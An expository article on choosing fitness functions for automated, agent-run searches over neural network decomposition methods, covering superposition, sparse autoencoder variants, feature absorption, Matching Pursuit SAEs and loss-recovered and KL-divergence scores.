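# Fitness functions for an automated search over neural network decomposition methods

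## What a search for decomposition methods is and what it needs

A trained neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the network does its task well. Training does not record what any particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how such networks compute their answers. Its usual first step is a decomposition, which describes the network as a collection of simpler parts that together reproduce its weights, its behaviour or its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it processes an input). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that reverse engineering needs parts that people can study in relative isolation, and that it is not obvious which parts to choose.

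AI agents can now propose, code and test hundreds of decomposition methods. A search of this kind needs a fitness function, which is the score or set of scores used to decide which methods to keep. Researchers designed most current scores with sparse autoencoders in mind. It is an open question whether any current score could lead a search to a new kind of part, or only to better versions of the sparse autoencoder.

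### Neurons, superposition and the unit of analysis

A decomposition's unit of analysis is the kind of part it uses. The neuron is the obvious candidate, since the network already comes divided into neurons, each of which produces a single number. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a list of neurons would be most of the decomposition. Some neurons in image models do respond to just one thing, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons are rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several apparently unrelated things.

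Their explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input that it tracks) than it has dimensions. A layer with *d* neurons can have only *d* perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other, so when one is present, others look slightly present too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, interfering features are seldom present together, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out the small errors.

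Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

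Superposition is still the textbook account, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), claims that the number of features is far larger than the number of dimensions. But several groups now dispute that neurons mix unrelated concepts as much as the field had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

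In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons that first convinced the field of superposition. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now assigns one main meaning to about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7% of the model's neurons in 2023. The same article reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture this way. Since neurons are still a serious candidate for the units of a decomposition, an automated search needs a fitness function that can score them.

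If the superposition hypothesis is right, the natural unit is a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. Sparse autoencoders learn such directions. Their unit is the latent, which has a rule for when it fires and a direction it then adds to the reconstruction.

A unit can also be a piece of a weight matrix. A weight matrix $W$ turns one vector of activations into another, and Bushnaq and colleagues write it as a sum of rank-one matrices, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. Each piece, called a parameter subcomponent, takes the dot product of the input with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. Parameter subcomponents are part of the network's weights, unlike latents, which are part of the data passing through the network.

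### The sparse autoencoder and its variants

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It does dictionary learning: it looks for a set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $h$ with one entry per latent, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

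$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction belonging to one latent. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths of all active latents, weighted by $\lambda$. This sum is a trainable stand-in for L0, the average number of latents active on one input. The columns of $W_D$ must keep a fixed length during training. Otherwise, the SAE could shrink every entry of $h$, lengthen the columns to compensate, and lower its penalty without becoming any sparser.

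Most later designs change one piece of this recipe:

- A TopK SAE keeps the *k* strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, which makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same cut across a whole batch of inputs, so that *k* is only an average and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets it to zero whenever it falls below.
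- A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone, which pushes general concepts to the front.

For the Matryoshka design, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the loss as a sum over nested prefixes of the dictionary, with sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the last prefix is the full dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

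Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, which is zero if TopK or BatchTopK limits the number of active latents instead. The last term is optional and discourages latents that never fire.

### From a forum comment to a working loop

The SAE was an obvious target for automation because there were so many small changes to try. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Can, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) announced *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs. They chose not to merge the results into one number, because the best SAE depended on the task. In a comment on the post, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea proposed studying whether automated scientists could use the evaluations as proxies (measurable scores that stand in for the quality people actually want) to find better SAE designs, for instance Pareto improvements, which raise some scores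 and lower none. Cirstea also wondered whether adding more metrics would help, as extra unit tests seem to help when language models write code.

Adam Karvonen, one of the suite's creators, replied that the field still had many easy ideas left and that a training run often cost around $1, so agents could afford to test many of them. The $1 estimate covered six SAEs, one at each of six sparsity levels, with about 16,000 latents each. It assumed 200 million tokens of text and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and included computing the activations. Nanda added that such a search should compute the activations once and save them.

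A dollar pays only for training. David Chanin, who later ran a search of this kind, estimated that properly evaluating one design change on a real language model costs $1,000 or more, because the scores are noisy and each comparison needs repeated runs at several sparsity levels.

People have begun to automate the search for better SAEs. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, April 2025) listed SAE variations among the research that agents could soon handle. A commenter, jacquesthibs, who named Cirstea as a collaborator, replied that a project in the mentorship programme SPAR was already trying SAE variants and running SAEBench automatically, with results to follow. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin had Anthropic's model Claude work on this task using synthetic data. One reader replied that a group of Claude agents had done the same task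 two weeks earlier and found a different solution. These projects search for decomposition methods, whereas other agents, such as those in *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, look for features inside a given model without changing the unit of analysis.

The loop itself is simple.

1. An agent reads the task description, the current best code and the notes on earlier attempts, and proposes a change.
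2. It writes the code for the new candidate.
3. It trains the candidate, usually on saved activations from one layer.
4. A fixed script computes the score.
5. If the score beats the current best, the candidate becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent notes the failure and drops it.
6. The agent starts again, until the budget runs out.

Chanin's setup was little more than a text file describing the task, an instruction to follow it, and a program that repeated the instruction.

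### Three things that can limit the search

The most visible limit on a search is the range of methods it can propose. An agent told to improve working SAE code will mostly return SAE code, and may only adjust numerical settings such as the learning rate. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) examines this worry in a case study of 10,469 experiments that agents ran over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. It concludes that, on that task, the agents were doing research rather than just tuning hyperparameters. But to one reader of Chanin's post, a well-known language-model search by the researcher Andrej Karpathy seemed mostly to tweak settings. Better instructions and more capable agents can loosen this limit.

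The scoring interface is what a candidate must supply before a script can compute its score. The SAEBench tests require an encoder and a decoder for one layer's activations. They encode an activation, inspect or switch off some latents, decode the rest and measure what changed. A method that splits weight matrices has no such encoder or decoder, so it would get no score, and the search loop would treat it like code that crashed. Even an agent free to propose any method would soon learn from its notes that only candidates built like SAEs survive.

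The score must also rank better candidates above worse ones among those that fit the interface, and random variation can be larger than the real differences between them. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and the score's run-to-run noise is normally distributed. The luckiest change will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the loop will keep it. This can easily happen with real SAE scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, found that even the suite's most reliable metric is poor at separating variants of one SAE architecture. The standard protection is a held-out score, computed on tests not used in the search. It guards against luck and overfitting, but not against a score that measures the wrong thing.

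### A new unit or a variant

Hobbhahn sorts automated interpretability research by difficulty. The easiest work is swapping one SAE activation function for another, followed by improving a single step of an existing method. The hardest is inventing a new paradigm, such as an early form of parameter decomposition. For this, Hobbhahn mainly advises getting very clear about how to evaluate entirely new approaches, which people have struggled with for five years, according to the post.

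The kind of result a search has produced depends on what the method splits and what kind of mathematical object each part is. An ordinary SAE splits a layer's activation vector, and each part is a learned direction with a strength on each input. A candidate uses a new unit if it differs from the SAE in either respect; otherwise it is a variant, however original its training procedure.

| Method | What it splits | What one part is | Result |
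|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs | Activations of a layer | A learned direction | Variant |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | Activations of a layer | A learned direction | Variant |
| Neurons | Activations of a layer | A coordinate that the network already has | New unit |
| Transcoder | The step from one set of activations to another | A learned detector and the direction it writes | New unit |
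| Parameter subcomponents | Weight matrices | A rank-one matrix | New unit |
| Polytopes | Activation space | A region | New unit |

The Matryoshka loss changes how an SAE learns and which directions it finds, but the result is still a dictionary of directions, so it does not count as a new method here. The Matching Pursuit SAE is harder to classify because it has no encoder. It picks the direction that best matches the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Its parts are still directions, so it is not new in this sense either. Transcoders are the closest case, and they narrowly count as new. Their code is nearly the same as an SAE's, but they describe a step of computation because they predict the activations at one point in the network from those at another.

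*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) drops the assumption that a feature is a single direction and proposes polytopes, which are regions of activation space, as the unit instead. People proposed both polytopes and parameter subcomponents without an automated search.

The test does not measure merit. A variant can be worth more to a working researcher than a new unit that nobody can interpret.

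### Why every score on a language model is a proxy

All of this is harder because nobody can check a candidate's parts against the real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the lack of ground truth about a language model's "true features" a key obstacle to improving SAEs, and Can and colleagues say this lack led the field to measure and optimise sparsity instead.

Besides lacking labels, researchers have a more basic problem: they have not agreed on what a true part of a network would be. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and used the last, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, which they conceded was slightly circular. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to find a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but note in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

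A proxy can become badly misleading when a search optimizes it hard. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time. It would have the best possible error and sparsity, but it would be a lookup table with one entry per input and would explain nothing about the network.

Synthetic data avoids the problem of missing labels because the experimenter puts the features in and can check whether a method recovers them. But this means the experimenter has also chosen the unit of analysis. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, every data vector is a weighted sum of directions drawn from a known set of 16,384, plus a constant offset. The benchmark can test whether an SAE recovers those directions, but it cannot test a method that splits weight matrices, because no network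 produced the data and there are no weights to split.

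## Reconstruction error and sparsity on data with known features

The two most common scores for an SAE are how accurately it reconstructs activations and how few latents it uses to do so. Neither needs labels or knowledge of the true features, so an automated search can compute both for every candidate. Experiments on synthetic data show whether candidates that score well also find the true features.

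### Why the two scores go together

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by the mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so they often convert it to explained variance:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the average activation every time scores 0. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents.

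Neither explained variance nor L0 is useful alone. An SAE with two latents per coordinate of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative, can copy its input exactly. Its explained variance is then 1, but its latents only represent the original coordinates. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, so about 2,304 latents would fire on every input. An SAE whose latents never fire has a perfect L0 of 0, but its explained variance is 0 when its decoder bias equals the average activation.

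The search therefore needs to consider the two scores together. A candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate beats it on one score without losing on the other. Researchers usually train each design at several sparsity levels, plot explained variance against L0, and judge the design with the higher curve to be better. A search could do the same, or fix L0 and maximise explained variance.

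Fixing L0 can exclude a serious candidate, the layer's own neurons. This decomposition copies the neurons' activations, so it reconstructs them perfectly and its L0 is the number of active neurons. If a search fixes L0 at 50 and several hundred neurons are active, the neurons are excluded however interpretable they are.

Reconstruction error is attractive for a search mainly because it is steady. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tracked SAEs throughout training and found that no SAEBench metric separated them as cleanly as mean squared error did. This steadiness makes a search less likely to keep a candidate that scored well only by chance.

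### Feature absorption

Suppose a layer represents "animal" on 30% of inputs and "dog" on 10%, and "dog" never appears without "animal". One dictionary has a separate latent for each concept. In another, the "dog" latent adds both the "animal" and "dog" directions, and the "animal" latent is off whenever "dog" is present.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, one per concept | Active latents, "dog" also carries "animal" |
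|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Animal other than a dog | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Average (L0) | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so a score based on error and L0 ranks the dictionary with the combined "dog" latent higher. But anyone using its "animal" latent to detect animals would miss every dog.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption and proved that the sparsity penalty encourages it. Let $f_1$ be the "animal" direction and $f_2$ the "dog" direction, perpendicular and each of length one. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 gives the degree of absorption. The "animal" latent detects $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the "dog" latent adds $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On a dog, the latents fire with strengths $1-\delta$ and $1$, and the reconstruction is

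$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both concepts and $p_{10}$ the share with only "animal", the average sum of latent strengths is $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$. This sum falls from 0.4 to 0.3 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so training can move all the way to full absorption without increasing the error. The proof allows the decoder columns to grow longer. If their length is fixed at one, the "dog" latent must fire at $\sqrt{2}$ and the sum falls only to about 0.34, but L0 still falls to 0.3.

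Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in a toy experiment with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could fire only alongside another, the SAE showed absorption. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S stayed off for the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and it carried enough of the "starts with S" direction for the model to name the first letter.

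Pushing harder on sparsity can also erase the specific concepts. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when it becomes cheaper to represent a whole family of concepts by the parent alone. If $k$ children are active and each latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents for the children cost $k\lambda$. A parent latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, where $\alpha$ measures how far each child differs from the parent. The parent alone is cheaper when

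$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested features, and none of them recovered the full dictionary or merged the features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about ten times as many active latents as there were active features. These SAEs therefore have a lot of room to lower L0, and a search would keep any training change that lowered it, even one that led to absorption.

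### How a correct dictionary can lose

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, but if L0 is too low, correlations between features are enough to spoil a dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created data with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, of which 11 were active on average. They compared trained SAEs with one built by hand from the true directions. With L0 limited to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the hand-built one had 4.88.

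The trained SAE had lower reconstruction error because it had only five latents to cover about eleven features. It reduced the error by adding to each latent a little of the features that tend to occur with it, and subtracting a little of those that tend not to. In a language model, for example, a latent for French poetry could include a small negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature. When L0 matched the true value, training recovered the features exactly.

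A better optimiser would not help, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, they started training from the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, and the SAE moved away from that solution. They concluded that the standard plots of sparsity against reconstruction would lead the field to reject a training method that found the perfect dictionary.

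Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence pointed to roughly 200 for the layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B that they examined, yet many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. A search rewarded for lowering L0 further would move away from that estimate.

### High explained variance with few features recovered

Even with the correct L0, good reconstruction does not guarantee good features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data vector by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE, giving each 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. For each true feature, they measured the cosine similarity between its direction and the nearest latent's direction, where 1 means identical.

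In the constant setting, every feature was equally common. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the variable setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in practice. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A search based only on explained variance and L0 would have rated all four equally.

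The feature frequencies help explain why. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's probability of firing from a log-uniform distribution between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firing, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE can miss the rarer half and lose almost no explained variance. If the rare features include the ones that matter most, such as signs of deception, a search that selects for explained variance will barely favor SAEs that recover them.

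This test is hard because 20 features are active at once in only 100 dimensions, and there are 32 times as many features as dimensions, so many different sets of 20 directions can add up to nearly the same vector. However, the features fire independently, with no hierarchy or correlation, which makes the test easier.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be larger and more realistic. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions. Their directions are random, with a short optimisation to reduce overlap. On average, a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it, which they estimate is the crowding that a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. To decide which directions to add up, and with what weights, the generator takes three steps:

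1. It decides which features fire. Common features fire on up to 40% of inputs and rare ones on as few as 0.05%, and a random correlation pattern makes some features tend to fire together.
2. It applies a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, three levels deep below the root, with four children per parent, covering 10,880 features. A child can fire only if its parent does, and two children of the same parent never fire together. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.
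3. It gives each active feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5. A child's strength also scales with its parent's.

About 34 features are active on an average input. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have too few latents for the number of features. Training one takes 15–20 minutes on a single high-end GPU, which makes the benchmark practical for a search.

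Since the true features are known, a script can calculate two further scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j^\top d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is a latent's direction and $d_i$ is the direction of the feature paired with it. The F1 score measures whether a latent fires at the right times. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present), averaged over all latents.

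MCC and F1 can both detect absorption. In the dog example, the "animal" latent fires on only two thirds of animals, so its F1 is 0.8. The "dog" latent's direction has a similarity of about 0.71 with the true "dog" direction, which lowers the MCC. The two scores can still give conflicting results. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the best directions and the best firing patterns occur at different values of L0.

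Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with L0 from 15 to 45, using five random seeds at each level. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, whereas simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the data contained enough information for a higher F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU ranked in the middle and were nearly tied. Raising L0 improved recall and reduced precision for every design. Making the features more correlated mostly raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1.

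Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, with their own training settings, and got a different ranking. They measured recovery as the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
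| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here Matryoshka is worst on both measures, and TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test, is best on both. At an L0 of 20, the four designs rank in the same order by explained variance as by recovery, so a search using explained variance would have chosen correctly. Differences in training and in how the two teams measured recovery may account for the conflict, but neither team explains it. Explained variance can evidently be a good guide among some candidates and a bad one among others. Because a search makes its own candidates, the most important question is whether any exist that reconstruct very well but recover little.

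### Matching Pursuit SAEs

There is at least one such design, and people found it without an automated search. It is the Matching Pursuit SAE, which at each step subtracts the contribution of the best-matching direction $w$ from $r_t$, the part of the input still unexplained:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w^\top r_t)\,w$$

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed this design in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, partly to handle hierarchies of concepts. They restate a classical guarantee that the unexplained part shrinks at every step, as long as it overlaps with some direction in the dictionary. The guarantee holds even if the dictionary is wrong. An ordinary encoder selects all its latents at once, so it cannot correct its errors in this way.

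On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance of the five designs, but poor MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to as few as 256 while keeping the same features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, which creates what they call superposition noise. As this noise increased, explained variance fell for the other four designs, as expected, but rose for Matching Pursuit even as its MCC and F1 fell. They interpret this to mean that the step-by-step encoder uses accidental overlaps between directions to fit the input, without learning the features that produced it.

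The same pattern appears on a real model, though the evidence is thinner. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them at L0s of 85 and 265. Matching Pursuit reconstructed best and Matryoshka worst. But Matching Pursuit did worse at isolating known concepts in one or a few latents and had much more absorption. Chanin cautioned that this was not a rigorous analysis.

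Chanin also pointed out that absorption can improve reconstruction at a fixed L0. In the dog example, absorption frees one latent on every input with a dog, so the SAE can use it for something else. An encoder that does this better will have both lower error and more absorption.

### What a search would choose

A search that maximised explained variance at a fixed L0 would keep Matching Pursuit from these five designs and discard Matryoshka, which recovered the features best in the same experiment. If the search also generated new designs, the score would favour those that absorb general concepts into specific ones and those that mix correlated features whenever L0 is too low. Finding rare features would add almost nothing to the score. The favoured designs would be better-scoring dictionaries of directions, and none would lead to a new unit of analysis.

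A search could even improve its score without changing the dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) froze the directions of a trained TopK SAE and used an optimiser to find better latent strengths for each input. Explained variance rose from 0.81 to 0.92, which the search loop would record as a large improvement. The new strengths were closer to the true ones, so the gain was real. But when they did the same with an SAE that had failed to find the right directions, explained variance rose from 0.40 to 0.42 and the strengths got no closer to the true ones.

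### Whether restricting the candidates helps

Rewarding reconstruction might still be safe if the search is restricted to methods with simple encoders and a hard limit on the number of active latents for each input. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it sets such a limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK limits only the average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a simple linear encoder may be hard to beat because it is too weak to exploit accidental overlaps.

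The case for hard limits is mixed. The Matching Pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench also used a fixed number of steps per input, and they recovered the features poorly. TopK can fail too, as Choi and colleagues found on data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, even with the limit correctly set to 60. The average similarity between learned and true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.81 with about 6,000 and 0.18 with about 12,000, which is little better than random directions would do. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's advantage disappeared. Versions with some weights frozen at random values stayed competitive with the fully trained one.

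Simple encoders have a weaker case still. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoder is not expressive enough to reach the solutions for which theory guarantees recovery. Choi and colleagues went further and removed the encoder. For each input, their method searches for the best non-negative strengths $a$ under a sparsity penalty:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_D a - b_D\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

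It then readjusts the chosen strengths without the penalty, updates the dictionary and repeats. An extra term discourages very similar directions from being active on the same input. This encoding is more powerful than an ordinary SAE's. The method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, which covered four dictionary sizes and four degrees of imbalance between common and rare features.

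An expressive encoder can help or harm, depending on how it is trained and on the data. Choi and colleagues used data with no hierarchy, so they did not test for absorption. Their extra term might not prevent it, because the term applies only to latents that are active together, and an absorbed "animal" latent is never active together with "dog".

Choi and colleagues found a promising score that needs no true features. They trained each SAE several times from different random starting points and measured how similar the resulting dictionaries were. Across their synthetic experiments, this agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. A search could add it to reconstruction and sparsity, though it would have to train each candidate more than once. Agreement could not be used alone, since a method that ignored the data and always returned the same dictionary would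 score perfectly. On synthetic data, a search can avoid this problem by rewarding F1 or MCC directly, and Chanin later had Claude try to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*.

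## Loss recovered and dictionaries trained on the network's output

Explained variance gives equal weight to every direction in an activation, although some directions may have little effect on later layers. Loss recovered measures how well the network still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The calculation does not depend on the kind of component that produced the reconstruction, so a search could in principle apply it to candidates that are very different from an SAE.

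### Three runs of the model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes loss recovered as three runs over the same text:

1. Run the model normally and record its loss, $L_{\mathrm{orig}}$.
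2. Run it again, but replace one layer's activations with their reconstruction and let the later layers continue from there. Record $L_{\mathrm{recon}}$.
3. Run it a third time with that layer ablated, which usually means setting its activations to zero. Record $L_{\mathrm{abl}}$.

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{abl}} - L_{\mathrm{recon}}}{L_{\mathrm{abl}} - L_{\mathrm{orig}}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{recon}} - L_{\mathrm{orig}}}{L_{\mathrm{abl}} - L_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

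A score of 1 means the reconstruction did not worsen the predictions, and 0 means it was no better than ablation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses zero ablation, applying it to 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens.

### How the baseline flatters a bad reconstruction

The second form of the formula divides the increase in loss from reconstruction by the increase from ablation, so almost any reconstruction scores well if ablation does enough damage. SAEs often work on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Zeroing it erases everything the model has computed about the text.

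The losses in the table below are measurements from a small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, which has an original loss of 2.71 and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. The ablation losses are assumed. For zero ablation, the table uses the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all its tokens, which is $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.83$. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

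| Loss with the decomposition | Loss recovered, ablation loss 10.83 | Loss recovered, ablation loss 7.5 | Training compute matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 82.4% |
| 2.84 | 0.984 | 0.973 | 26.9% |
| 2.94 | 0.972 | 0.952 | 11.8% |
| 3.02 | 0.962 | 0.935 | 8.0% |

Although the score of 0.972 is close to 1, the loss has risen by 0.23, so the model gives the correct token about a fifth less probability on average and predicts no better than it did when training was 12% complete. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported the same contrast for GPT-4. An SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

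Mean ablation, which replaces each activation with the average one, disrupts the model less because later layers still receive an input of typical size. On the residual stream, it still removes all information about the text. The model can then do no better than predict each token by its overall frequency, which the 7.5 column roughly represents. The scores spread out a little more, but 0.952 still sounds much better than 12% of the compute. The choice of ablation also matters in the study of circuits, the subnetworks that carry out particular tasks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores for how well a circuit reproduces the full model depend on details such as this.

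When a search compares candidates on one layer of one model, $L_{\mathrm{abl}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{orig}}$ are the same for every candidate, so either baseline gives the same ranking as the raw loss. The choice of baseline matters if the search averages the score over layers, adds it to other scores with fixed weights, or accepts any candidate above a threshold such as 0.95. Reporting the increase in loss directly avoids all three problems.

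Even with a different baseline, this kind of score would have another weakness. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with a frozen random encoder or decoder scored only modestly worse on it than fully trained SAEs. SAEs whose decoders could move only slightly from their random starting points closely matched the fully trained ones and sometimes beat them.

### Comparing whole predictions

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose that token is "her", and the original model gave 60% to "her" and nearly all the rest to "his". A reconstruction that gives 60% to "her" and nearly all the rest to "the" has the same loss, although the model now predicts something quite different. KL divergence compares the two distributions in full:

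$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the original model's probability for token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is its probability with the reconstruction in place. The divergence is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are equal for every token.

KL divergence also penalizes replacements that predict better than the network they are supposed to explain. On the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the small model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest parameter subcomponents that would predict "her" and found six, which together gave it a probability of 0.895. A score based on loss would count this difference from the original model as an improvement.

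SAEBench includes a KL score as well as a loss score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the formula for the KL score, which divides by the divergence under zero ablation and so compresses differences as the loss score does. A search would do better to use the raw divergence.

### Training on the output

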